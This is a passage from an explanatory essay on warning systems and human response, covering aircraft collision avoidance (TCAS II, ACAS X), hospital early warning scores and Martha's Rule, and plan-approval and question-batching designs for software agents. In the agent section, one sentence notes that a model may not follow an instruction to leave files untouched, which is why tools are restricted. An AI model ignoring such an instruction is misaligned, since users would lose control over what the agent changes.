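Lateness can't explain the worst results. For instructions to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that up to 22% of pilots went the wrong way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), puts the share of manoeuvres in the opposite direction at 34% across all types of advisory.

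It is unclear how dangerous this is, because *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine why pilots did not comply. A crew may ignore an advisory if it can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. The FAA attributes most cases of no response to crews who had the other aircraft in sight or were on parallel approaches to neighbouring runways. That could excuse many of the pilots who did nothing, but hardly those who flew in the opposite direction to the one advised.

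According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS II reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even counting the few it causes. But the FAA warns that this benefit falls significantly when pilots don't respond as the design assumes.

### Opposite manoeuvres and the Überlingen collision

Two converging aircraft may be no safer if both climb, so when both have TCAS II, their units coordinate opposite directions by radio. Usually one unit identifies the threat slightly earlier. It compares a climb with a descent, using the assumed pilot response, and selects the direction that gives more separation, unless the aircraft can get enough separation without crossing the other's altitude. In that case, it selects the direction that avoids crossing. It then sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction, and repeats it every second while the advisory lasts.

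Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. The unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a number unique to each aircraft, then reverses its choice.

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, even though this coordination worked. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller had already told the first crew to descend, and they did. The second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the collision would not have happened if TCAS had recognised the first crew's descent and told the second to climb instead. The software of the time didn't allow that reversal.

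If a resolution advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, the FAA now tells pilots to follow the advisory and never to manoeuvre against it. They may decline to respond if following it would endanger the flight or if they have the other aircraft clearly in sight. Once a crew reports that it is responding, the controller must not give instructions that contradict the advisory, and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the manoeuvre is over.

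The advisory takes priority partly because the controller has less information. Most controllers can't tell that a crew has received an advisory until the pilot reports it. The ground radar data for the Washington collision had one position every 4.7 seconds, while TCAS II tracks a nearby threat every second. But even a controller with perfect radar would have to defer to the advisory, because the two aircraft's advisories are coordinated and the other crew may already be following theirs. A controller's instruction would either repeat the advisory or send both aircraft in the same vertical direction.

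Engineers also changed the software so that version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, can reverse an advisory when both aircraft are climbing or both descending because one crew has disobeyed its instruction. A near-collision in Japan in 2001 had exposed the same weakness. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that this change fixed one specific problem, and that making the system robust in general requires a new design.

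### Replacing the rules with a table

TCAS II uses many hand-written rules that project aircraft paths in straight lines and assume the pilot always responds in the same way. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces these rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. Kochenderfer and colleagues, who helped develop ACAS X at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explain the method.

The designers divide all possible encounters into up to 10 million states, each a combination of the aircraft's positions and speeds. In each state the system can issue one of several advisories or none. A statistical model gives the probability of each state that could follow, so the system can allow for a pilot who does something unexpected. The designers then assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an advisory, with extra penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb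 or descent.

The computer uses dynamic programming to find the best action in each state, working backwards from the moment of the possible collision. It first gives each final state a penalty, high for a collision and zero for a miss. For each state one step earlier, it averages the penalties of the states that could follow each action, adds the penalty for any advisory, and chooses the action with the lowest total. It uses these lowest totals as the penalties for the step before, and repeats the process back to the start of the encounter.

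An invented example shows why working backwards reduces needless alerts. An aircraft is two altitude layers above another, and they will pass in two steps. Without an advisory, the aircraft has a 50% chance of staying in its layer at each step, a 25% chance of rising one layer and a 25% chance of sinking one. With an advisory, it always rises. The penalty is 100 units for a collision and 1 for an advisory.

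- If the system never issues an advisory, the aircraft collide only if the upper one sinks twice, a chance of 1 in 16. The expected cost is 6.25.
- An advisory now costs 1 and removes the danger.
- If the system waits one step and issues an advisory only if the aircraft has sunk, it pays 1 in a quarter of cases. The expected cost is 0.25.

A rule that compared only the first two options would issue the advisory immediately. Dynamic programming finds the third option because the table already contains the costs for the later step. Winder and Kuchar's alerting method uses the same reasoning about waiting.

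The real calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state every second and looks up the best action. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version in which both aircraft are in level flight. In that version, the best action is to give no alert once fewer than five seconds remain, because a pilot who needs five seconds to respond couldn't use it.

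How well the table works depends on the pilot model used to compute it. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a table computed for a pilot who always responds in the same way can be less safe when real pilots' responses vary. They extended the method to cover a range of responses, and the European compliance figures suggest that this extension is needed.

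FAA studies found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20% and gives 65% fewer alerts, according to the NTSB. These results come from simulations based on real encounters. ACAS X can also use the satellite positions and speeds that many aircraft broadcast, so the new table may not be the only cause of the improvement. By January 2026 no airline was using ACAS Xa, although its standard had been ready since 2018. Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system that they couldn't certify for European airspace, and Europe recognised the standard only in March 2025. No rule yet required airlines to switch.

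### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Only the jet had TCAS II.

The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the impact, when they were 448 feet above the ground. The aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots, which gives a tau of 18 seconds, so the alert came at roughly the intended time. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II suppresses these below 900 feet during a descent. If the jet had been 50 feet lower, the crew would not have heard the traffic advisory, because TCAS II gives no spoken alerts below 400 feet.

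The pilots did not discuss the advisory. They were turning towards the runway by hand, and they were trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The advisory was meant to prepare them for a further instruction, but the system could not give one at that height. Its two spoken words did not include the helicopter's position, so the pilots would have had to find the helicopter on a display before searching for it outside. They saw it about one second before the impact.

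The NTSB compared the alerts on the night with what other equipment could have provided.

| Time before impact | Alert | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 s | Spoken alert in the jet, with the helicopter's direction, height and distance | No, the jet lacked the equipment |
| 48 s | Alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Possibly, but their helmets could not receive the sound |
| 35 s | Second spoken alert in the jet | No, for the same reason |
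| About 27 s | Traffic advisory from ACAS Xa | No, the jet had TCAS II |
| 26 s | Conflict alert in the control tower | Yes |
| 19 s | "Traffic, traffic" in the jet | Yes |

The extra 40 seconds in the first row would have come from a traffic display that uses position broadcasts from other aircraft. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed it from radar.

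The limit near the ground is meant to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting beside the runway could trigger resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so much of this nuisance alerting can now be filtered out, but nobody lowered the limit. TCAS II has a separate limit for instructions to descend, which it stops giving at 1,100 feet because the ground leaves little room for them.

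Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower altitude limits for resolution advisories. When TCAS II could give them down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) fell by more than 65%. With ACAS Xa and the same limit, it fell by more than 90%. With its existing limits, which are the same as those of TCAS II, ACAS Xa would still have given no resolution advisory.

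The 90% figure is probably optimistic, because the simulated pilots obeyed every resolution advisory after five seconds. The simulation covered a single encounter, so we can't tell from it how many needless instructions a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings. A crew that climbs away from a harmless helicopter has to abandon its approach, close to the ground and in busy airspace.

The NTSB therefore recommended in January 2026 that the FAA first evaluate lower limits, and require them only if they prove safe. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners, and to add the other aircraft's position to the spoken traffic advisory. Only the FAA can turn these recommendations into rules.

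The FAA had already acted on the airspace in March 2025, when it removed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport from its charts and prohibited the use of two runways during certain helicopter operations. In November 2024, it had said that it would not pursue further requirements for equipment to broadcast or receive aircraft positions. After the collision, one of its senior officials told the investigators' hearing that the agency supported requiring receivers on new aircraft, and on all aircraft in airspace where they must already broadcast their positions.

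### Instructing a pilot and braking for a driver

In the last seconds before a collision, TCAS II instructs the pilot, while an automated car brakes or swerves by itself. This is largely because the pilot has more time. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds ahead, several times the five seconds that the designers allowed for the pilot to respond. At 110 km/h, the car acts alone when only about three seconds are left, and its driver may be reading.

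Pilots also have advantages that a carmaker can't count on a car's owner having. They have practised the response, they sit at the controls with a second pilot, and a traffic advisory has usually given them time to prepare.

The manoeuvres also require different information. A car can brake in its lane without coordinating with the obstacle, and it can stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, and the right direction depends on what the other aircraft does. Terrain or an aircraft without a transponder may also make the advised direction dangerous, and TCAS II detects neither. A pilot can decline the advisory in such cases, which is a good reason to keep a human in charge of the decision but a weaker reason to make the human fly the manoeuvre.

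Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the cockpit display that guides manual flying, to help crews follow resolution advisories. Another function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. The A380 and A350 can fly the advised climb or descent without any action by the pilot, according to the press report *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Airbus introduced this partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or in the wrong way. An autopilot that responded at once would save the five seconds allowed for the pilot to respond, adding about 125 feet of separation at the standard rate of climb.

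## Hospital early warning scores and the call for help

Hospital patients usually show warning signs in the hours before they collapse, such as faster breathing, a rising pulse or falling blood pressure. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, such signs are often present around 24 hours before a ward patient dies or moves to intensive care, but staff sometimes miss them. A nurse with several patients has to recognise the signs early enough for a doctor or a specialist team to come and treat the patient. An automated car can stop if its driver doesn't respond, but a patient keeps getting worse if nobody comes, so the ward's only fallback is to call someone else.

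### Points for six measurements

Hospitals in England use a score called NEWS2 to decide when to call for help. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the method. A nurse takes six measurements, gives each one 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from the healthy range, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The total runs from 0 to 20.

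| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
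| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A second oxygen scale applies to patients whose lung disease makes a saturation of 88–92% the right target. On the ordinary scale, they would score points for a reading within that range, and staff might give them too much oxygen.

In the college's chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the total score determines who must come and when the nurse must check the patient again.

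| Score | Longest interval to the next check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 points for one measurement | 1 hour | The ward's medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | 1 hour | Urgent assessment by a clinician or team trained in acute illness |
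| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, who consider moving the patient to intensive care or a high-dependency unit |

The two thresholds work somewhat like an airliner's two advisories, except that even the milder alert brings a clinician to the bedside. The chart uses the words "urgent" and "emergency" but doesn't give response times in minutes, which hospitals agree locally.

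When the college chose the thresholds, it considered both how well each score predicted death and how often it would trigger an alert. It argued that a system that was too sensitive would have overwhelmed hospitals. Figures from 20 British emergency departments support a threshold at 5. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 8% of those who first scored below 5 died or went to intensive care, compared with 23% of those who scored 5 or 6. The rate rose much less, to 27%, for those who scored 7 or 8.

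### One patient over an hour

A patient who is breathing ordinary air, without extra oxygen, has these measurements an hour apart:

| | First check | Points | One hour later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 1 | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112 | 0 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 104 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
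| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | | **7** |

None of these changes looks dramatic, yet the required response rises from a nurse's assessment to an emergency team. No measurement scores 3 points at either check, so a rule triggered only by an extreme value would not have led to a call for help. The college's main objection to such rules is that a patient can reach a total of 12 without any extreme value.

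The score is also coarse. At the first check, one more breath a minute would have raised the total to 5 and triggered an urgent review. The fall in oxygen saturation and the rise in temperature added no points.

### The interval to the next check

After a score of 3, the next check is due in four to six hours. The ward has the second set of measurements only because a nurse chose to come back early. On the minimum schedule, nobody would have recorded the 7 until three to five hours after the patient reached it.

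A low score therefore delays the next check, which could show that the score was misleading. If a patient starts to deteriorate at a random moment between checks, staff find out three hours later on average when checks are six hours apart, and half an hour later when they are hourly. Similarly, a car approaching fog may detect it late if it measures visibility infrequently.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. A six-hour gap between checks could use up all of that time before anyone knew there was a problem. Checking everyone hourly would solve this, but on a ward with 28 patients it would mean 672 sets of measurements a day instead of 112.

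### Accuracy and the number of alerts

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the records of 362,926 stays at seven American hospital sites between 2019 and 2023. The patient deteriorated in 4.6% of stays, which they defined as dying on a ward or being transferred directly from a ward to intensive care. They used the original NEWS as the baseline because NEWS2 was no better at distinguishing patients who deteriorated from those who did not. The table compares NEWS with eCART, a machine-learning model, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary model built into the most widely used American hospital records system. The researchers chose thresholds for the two models that roughly matched NEWS scores of 5 and 7.

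| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations preceded by an alert | Positive predictive value over 24 hours | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS 5 | 32% | 84% | 9.5% | 31 hours |
| eCART 94 | 20% | 84% | 17.3% | 22 hours |
| Epic index 41 | 33% | 82% | 6.3% | 31 hours |
| NEWS 7 | 14% | 67% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| eCART 97 | 13% | 76% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| Epic index 54 | 10% | 54% | 14.5% | 1 hour |

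Raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 more than halves the number of patients who set off an alert and doubles the positive predictive value. But the higher threshold also cuts the median lead time from 31 hours to 8 and misses another sixth of the deteriorations, which is the usual tradeoff when reducing false alarms for a rare event.

The researchers counted each missed event as a lead time of zero, so the Epic index's one-hour lead time mostly reflects the 46% of deteriorations it missed. The long lead times may be partly coincidence. At a NEWS threshold of 5, a quarter of the lead times exceeded 110 hours, and an alert more than four days before a transfer may have been triggered by a different problem that had already passed.

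Accuracy falls as the prediction window lengthens. Edelson and colleagues found that the scores generally performed best at predicting deaths within 12 hours and worst at predicting deterioration within 48. *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, a plan for refining the score, describes its accuracy as limited, particularly beyond 24 hours. Even within 24 hours of a deterioration, only about half of NEWS readings were 5 or more.

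Some alerts are counted as false alarms because they worked: an alert leads to antibiotics, the patient recovers on the ward, and no deterioration is recorded. The positive predictive values therefore understate the share of alerts that concerned patients who needed help. However, Edelson and colleagues could not tell how many of the correct alerts gave staff new information.

Machine learning can reduce the burden. At the lower threshold, eCART caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while alerting staff to 41,540 fewer patients. It uses dozens more inputs, including trends such as the highest breathing rate in the past day, which may help it ignore readings that are abnormal but stable. The lead researcher has a post at AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so an independent comparison would be welcome. But the Epic index did worse than NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, so a hospital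 can't assume that a more complex model is better.

The Royal College of Physicians expects about 20% of sets of measurements in a typical large British hospital to score 5 or more on NEWS and 10% to score 7 or more, whereas the American study found 6% and 1.8%. Part of the gap may come from how often nurses check each patient. Suppose 25 of a hospital's 500 patients score 5 or more and nurses check them hourly, and the other 475 every six hours. Those 25 patients, 5% of the total, would account for 600 of the 2,500 daily checks, or 24%. A doctor can cover several of these readings in one visit, but an automatic system that sent a message for each would send 600 a day.

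### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction model involved a different Epic product, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. At the threshold the hospital used, the model gave alerts in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. It ranked a random patient with sepsis above one without 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

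Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. That year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clarified that software which uses health records to detect deterioration and alert staff is a medical device under its oversight. By the time of the six-score comparison, the FDA had cleared only two general early warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index, which left the Epic Deterioration Index without clearance.

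In a later study at Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the sepsis model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as models that predict driver takeovers do well once the driver has touched the brake.

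### Whether the warnings save lives

A score can predict death accurately without preventing it. In *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed studies that compared care with and without the score. Across 11 studies, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score (95% interval 6% to 34%), but they rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Seventeen of the 20 included studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, with no separate control group, so any other improvement in care over the same period would also make the score look more effective.

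Making a score digital doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* reports that replacing paper charts with an electronic system, introduced to wards in stages, had no significant effect on deaths, length of stay or unplanned intensive care admissions. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* covers five studies, and none found a significant difference in mortality.

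Larger studies have tested three different ways of connecting a warning to a response.

MERIT tested the response more than the prediction. Hillman and colleagues (2005) randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Ward staff could call the team when a patient had one extreme measurement, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic pressure below 90, or when they were seriously worried. Emergency calls were more frequent in hospitals with the team, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 with the team and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

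Staff often didn't call the team, so the trial doesn't show that such teams are useless. Of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, only 30% had a visit from the team. Outcomes also improved in both groups during the study, which made a difference harder to detect. The criteria were crude and triggered late. The patient who scored 7 on NEWS2 met none of the numerical criteria, so the team could have been called only if a nurse was worried.

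*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes a model used at **Kaiser Permanente**, an American health care organisation, to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. Its alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, who reviewed the patient's records. If the alert seemed justified, they contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and spoke to the doctor.

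The programme reached 19 hospitals one after another, so the researchers could compare 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which a patient reached the same risk but nobody received the alert. After adjustment, patients in the first group were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% interval, 10% to 22%). The researchers did not randomise the hospitals. Edelson and colleagues also note that the programme had not shown a matching improvement in patients' care, so it is unclear what the nurses did that saved lives. There is firmer evidence on this point for an earlier version of eCART. After hospitals introduced it, deaths among high-risk patients fell, and staff moved patients to intensive care sooner and repeated their measurements more often.

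**CONCERN** makes nurses' worry visible to the rest of the team. *Nurses as guardians of time* explains that the system converts patterns in nurses' record-keeping into a risk score. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to take extra measurements or write more comments, often before the measurements look alarming. Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 units in two American health systems to show the score or continue with usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays.

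In the results as first published, patients in units with the score had a 36% lower risk of death at any given moment (95% interval, 22% to 47%), and their stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, refer to a later correction to the trial. An effect this large from a coloured indicator in the patient record needs to be replicated elsewhere before a hospital relies on it.

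If transfers to intensive care rise while deaths fall, the warning may have worked, because staff who act early transfer some patients who would otherwise have stayed on the ward. Studies that count every transfer as a bad outcome can therefore make a useful warning look harmful.

Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of three kinds of ward surveillance and found that none was clearly best. Compared with usual care, the odds ratios for death were 0.91 with fixed rules such as NEWS, 1.22 with predictive models and 0.70 with continuous monitoring. All three intervals included both substantial benefit and substantial harm, and the researchers have very low confidence in the comparisons. The pooled mortality data cover only 13,716 observations, too few to include the CONCERN trial, which reported results in a form that Yin and colleagues analysed separately. The estimate for continuous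 monitoring is in the direction one would expect if long gaps between checks led to more deaths.

### Who receives the alert and who is free to come

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who received the warning, but together they suggest that the recipient matters at least as much as the model.

| | Who received the warning | Did someone have to respond? | Effect on deaths |
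|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | Ward staff, who had to notice the signs and call | The team, once called | No clear effect |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, who screened it first | Yes | 16% lower risk |
| CONCERN | Anyone looking at the patient's record | No | 36% lower risk |

In Kaiser's hospitals, a nurse who had no bedside patients and whose job was to judge alerts reviewed each one first. Ward staff heard only about the alerts this nurse considered real, so false alarms took up less of their attention. The extra step requires enough lead time. A warning 12 hours ahead easily gives a nurse several minutes to read the record, but a driver approaching a fog bank could not wait for a second opinion.

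Sending every alert to the patient's own nurse seems to work less well. Bedoya and colleagues (2019), whose study Scott and colleagues include, examined a system that did this whenever NEWS reached 7. They found little effect among 85,322 American patients. The nurse has often entered the abnormal measurements personally, so the alert may only interrupt their work.

A hospital at Stanford University got better results with the Epic Deterioration Index, one of the least accurate scores in the six-score comparison. It sent the alert to the nurse and the doctor together and asked them to discuss the patient. According to Edelson and colleagues, patients who crossed the alert threshold appeared less likely to need an emergency team or intensive care than those who didn't. The study was small, and that threshold would have caught only 30% of deteriorations in Edelson and colleagues' own data,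 but the study suggests that an alert can help by prompting a nurse and a doctor to talk.

CONCERN is the main evidence against requiring a response, since it succeeded even though staff were free to ignore the score. It may have succeeded because it gave doctors information that only the nurses had. Requiring a visit for every raised score could also do harm where there are too few staff to make the visits. The Royal College of Physicians recommends that response teams be available day and night and "free of other clinical responsibilities". Without such a team, a doctor called to one patient because of a NEWS2 score has to leave another, and a delayed doctor may arrive too late even if the warning came eight hours ahead.

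### Calling for help without a score

The college states that any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the NEWS2 score. But a nurse's worry helps only if the doctor listens, and until recently families in most English hospitals had no formal way to call in a second team. The college also says that staff should not use the score for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to illness.

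Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021. An inquest found that a change in her care could have prevented her death, according to the BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success*. Her mother campaigned for what became Martha's Rule. It lets patients, families and staff request a rapid review by a different team if they believe nobody is responding to a patient's decline. It also requires staff to ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

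NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer to intensive care or other specialist care, and another 1,930 led to a different change in treatment. More than a third of the other 9,145 calls raised other clinical concerns, such as delayed medicines or tests, and a similar number concerned poor communication.

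From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a call for help. It would not have done so in 1,816 (81%) of the 2,255 deterioration calls with an earlier score. Staff changed the treatment or moved the patient after 1,248 of those calls. This is good evidence that people notice trouble that a score misses. It doesn't mean that scores miss 81% of deteriorations, because patients with high scores usually get a review anyway, so their families have less reason to call. NHS England warns against using the data to compare ways of raising the alarm. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of these patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later.

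In the other 439 cases, someone felt the need to call even though the score was already high enough to bring help, and 82% of these calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A more accurate score would have made little difference for those patients, because the ward had already been warned and the failure was a missing or inadequate response.

Families have not overwhelmed the service so far, despite fears that they would. In March 2026, hospitals received 1,180 calls, or between five and six per reporting site. That is less than one call per 1,000 admissions, whereas a NEWS threshold of 5 would have triggered an alert in almost a third of the American stays. Monthly calls have risen from 248 in the first month and are still rising as more wards join.

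The government announced in June 2026 that the scheme would cover all maternity services (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026), whose pregnant patients NEWS2 does not cover. Accident and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028 (Healthcare Today, *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es*, 2026). The scheme will be harder to run there, because many people in the waiting rooms are acutely ill and the teams who would answer the calls are already busy. A national evaluation will examine patients' outcomes and the staff the scheme requires (NHS England, *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*, 2026).

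## Plan approval and batched questions for software agents

A software agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or using websites. When it has a question, its user has to come back to the keyboard to answer, just as a clinician has to be free to respond to a warning on a ward.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to move the customer records to a new database, which will take several hours. The owner could foresee some of the decisions, such as whether the shop may go offline during the switch. Others appear only during the work, such as when the agent finds two customers registered under one email address. The password for the old database may also stop working halfway through. At the end, the agent will be about to permanently delete the old database.

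These decisions resemble the events in the lane keeping rules.

| Driving class | Counterpart in the shop | When to ask | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Taking the shop offline | Before the work starts | Leave the shop online and do the other steps |
| Unplanned event | Two customers with one email address | On discovery, or with the next batch of questions | Set those records aside and carry on |
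| Failure | A password that stops working | At once | Do whatever doesn't need the password |
| Imminent collision risk | Deleting the old database | Before the command runs | Don't delete it |

Nobody seems to have drawn this analogy in print. The closest published idea is a scale of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Like SAE's levels for cars, such a scale describes who is in charge and doesn't sort decisions by how far ahead they can be foreseen.

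The analogy with driving fails for imminent events. A car about to hit a pallet has to act alone because the danger comes from the road and the driver has no time to respond. With a software agent, the danger usually comes from its own next action, so it should do nothing until a human has answered.

Pausing is also much safer for an agent than for a car on a motorway. A paused agent usually harms nobody, so a late question mostly wastes time. But an agent that pauses halfway through the switch may leave the shop unable to take orders, and some tasks have deadlines. Say the new database must be running by 9:00, the owner sleeps from 23:00 to 7:00, and four hours of work depend on the answer about shared email addresses. If the agent asks at 22:30, it can finish in the night, but if it asks at 23:30, it gets the answer at 7:00 and finishes at 11:00 at the earliest. With a deadline, the central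 inequality applies again, so the agent must foresee the question early enough to leave time for the human's response and the remaining work.

An agent can also read every customer record and ask its questions before it changes any of them. A car can't check a foggy road in advance, because it would have to drive through the fog to do so.

### Planning before anything changes

Leading coding agents use this ability in a planning phase, when they may inspect things but not change them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads files, runs commands to explore, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan, but does not edit source code, according to *Choose a permission mode* in the product's documentation. The user then approves the plan or asks for changes. Planning doesn't remove the other checks, so the user may still have to approve individual commands along the way.

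Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar phase, in which the agent can use only a subset of its tools. It can search and read the code but can't modify any file except its own plans. Limiting the tools is more dependable than instructing the model to leave the files alone, because a model may not follow the instruction.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a read-only setting too. Its planning instructions, in a revision titled *plan prompt (#9975)*, call for a plan that is "decision complete", meaning that whoever carries it out has no decisions left to make. In the terms of the lane keeping rules, this is an attempt to turn every unplanned event into a planned one. A later revision by Baumann, in *plan mode*, has the agent explore first, show the user a short summary, and draft the full plan only after the user approves the direction. The instructions also have the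 agent look up facts itself rather than ask the user for information that is already in the files.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that lets the user rewrite the plan as well as approve it. It works as follows:

1. The system judges whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't.
2. It writes a plan in plain-language steps and assigns each step to one of its agents, such as a web browser or a programmer. The user can also get steps.
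3. The user edits the steps, comments on them or requests a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts.
4. The system carries out the steps. If it needs a new plan, the user has to approve that too.
5. Before each action, a guard checks whether the action could be irreversible. Developers have labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user must approve the "always" actions, and a language model decides which of the "maybe" actions the user should see.

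Uploading a file is always irreversible on this scheme, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.

Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, and many edited the plan to add their own preferences. Several wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two wanted the questions grouped into one interruption. Half of the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants wanted to approve payments.

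Mozannar and colleagues also tested the prototype on 162 general research puzzles, with a language model playing the user. The system solved 30.3% of the tasks without a user and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. With the simulated user, it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but that user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The experiment therefore supports involving a knowledgeable person, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the questions.

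For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers drafted plans with their agents and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. They found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed. One had to specify the programming language even when it seemed obvious, and others wondered at what point explaining a task would take longer than doing it.

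### When to ask ahead

A planning phase can produce more questions than a user wants to answer, so the agent needs a way to choose which ones to ask early. Let c be the minutes it takes to answer a question. If the agent asks later, the user also loses s minutes of focus to the interruption, and the agent waits w minutes for the answer. Let p be the probability that the question will matter, and q the probability that an early answer will be out of date by the time it is needed.

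Asking ahead always costs c. It saves c + s + w if the question turns out to matter and the answer still holds, which has a probability of p(1 − q). The agent should therefore ask ahead if

c < p(1 − q)(c + s + w)

The values in this table are invented, with c at 2 minutes and s at 5.

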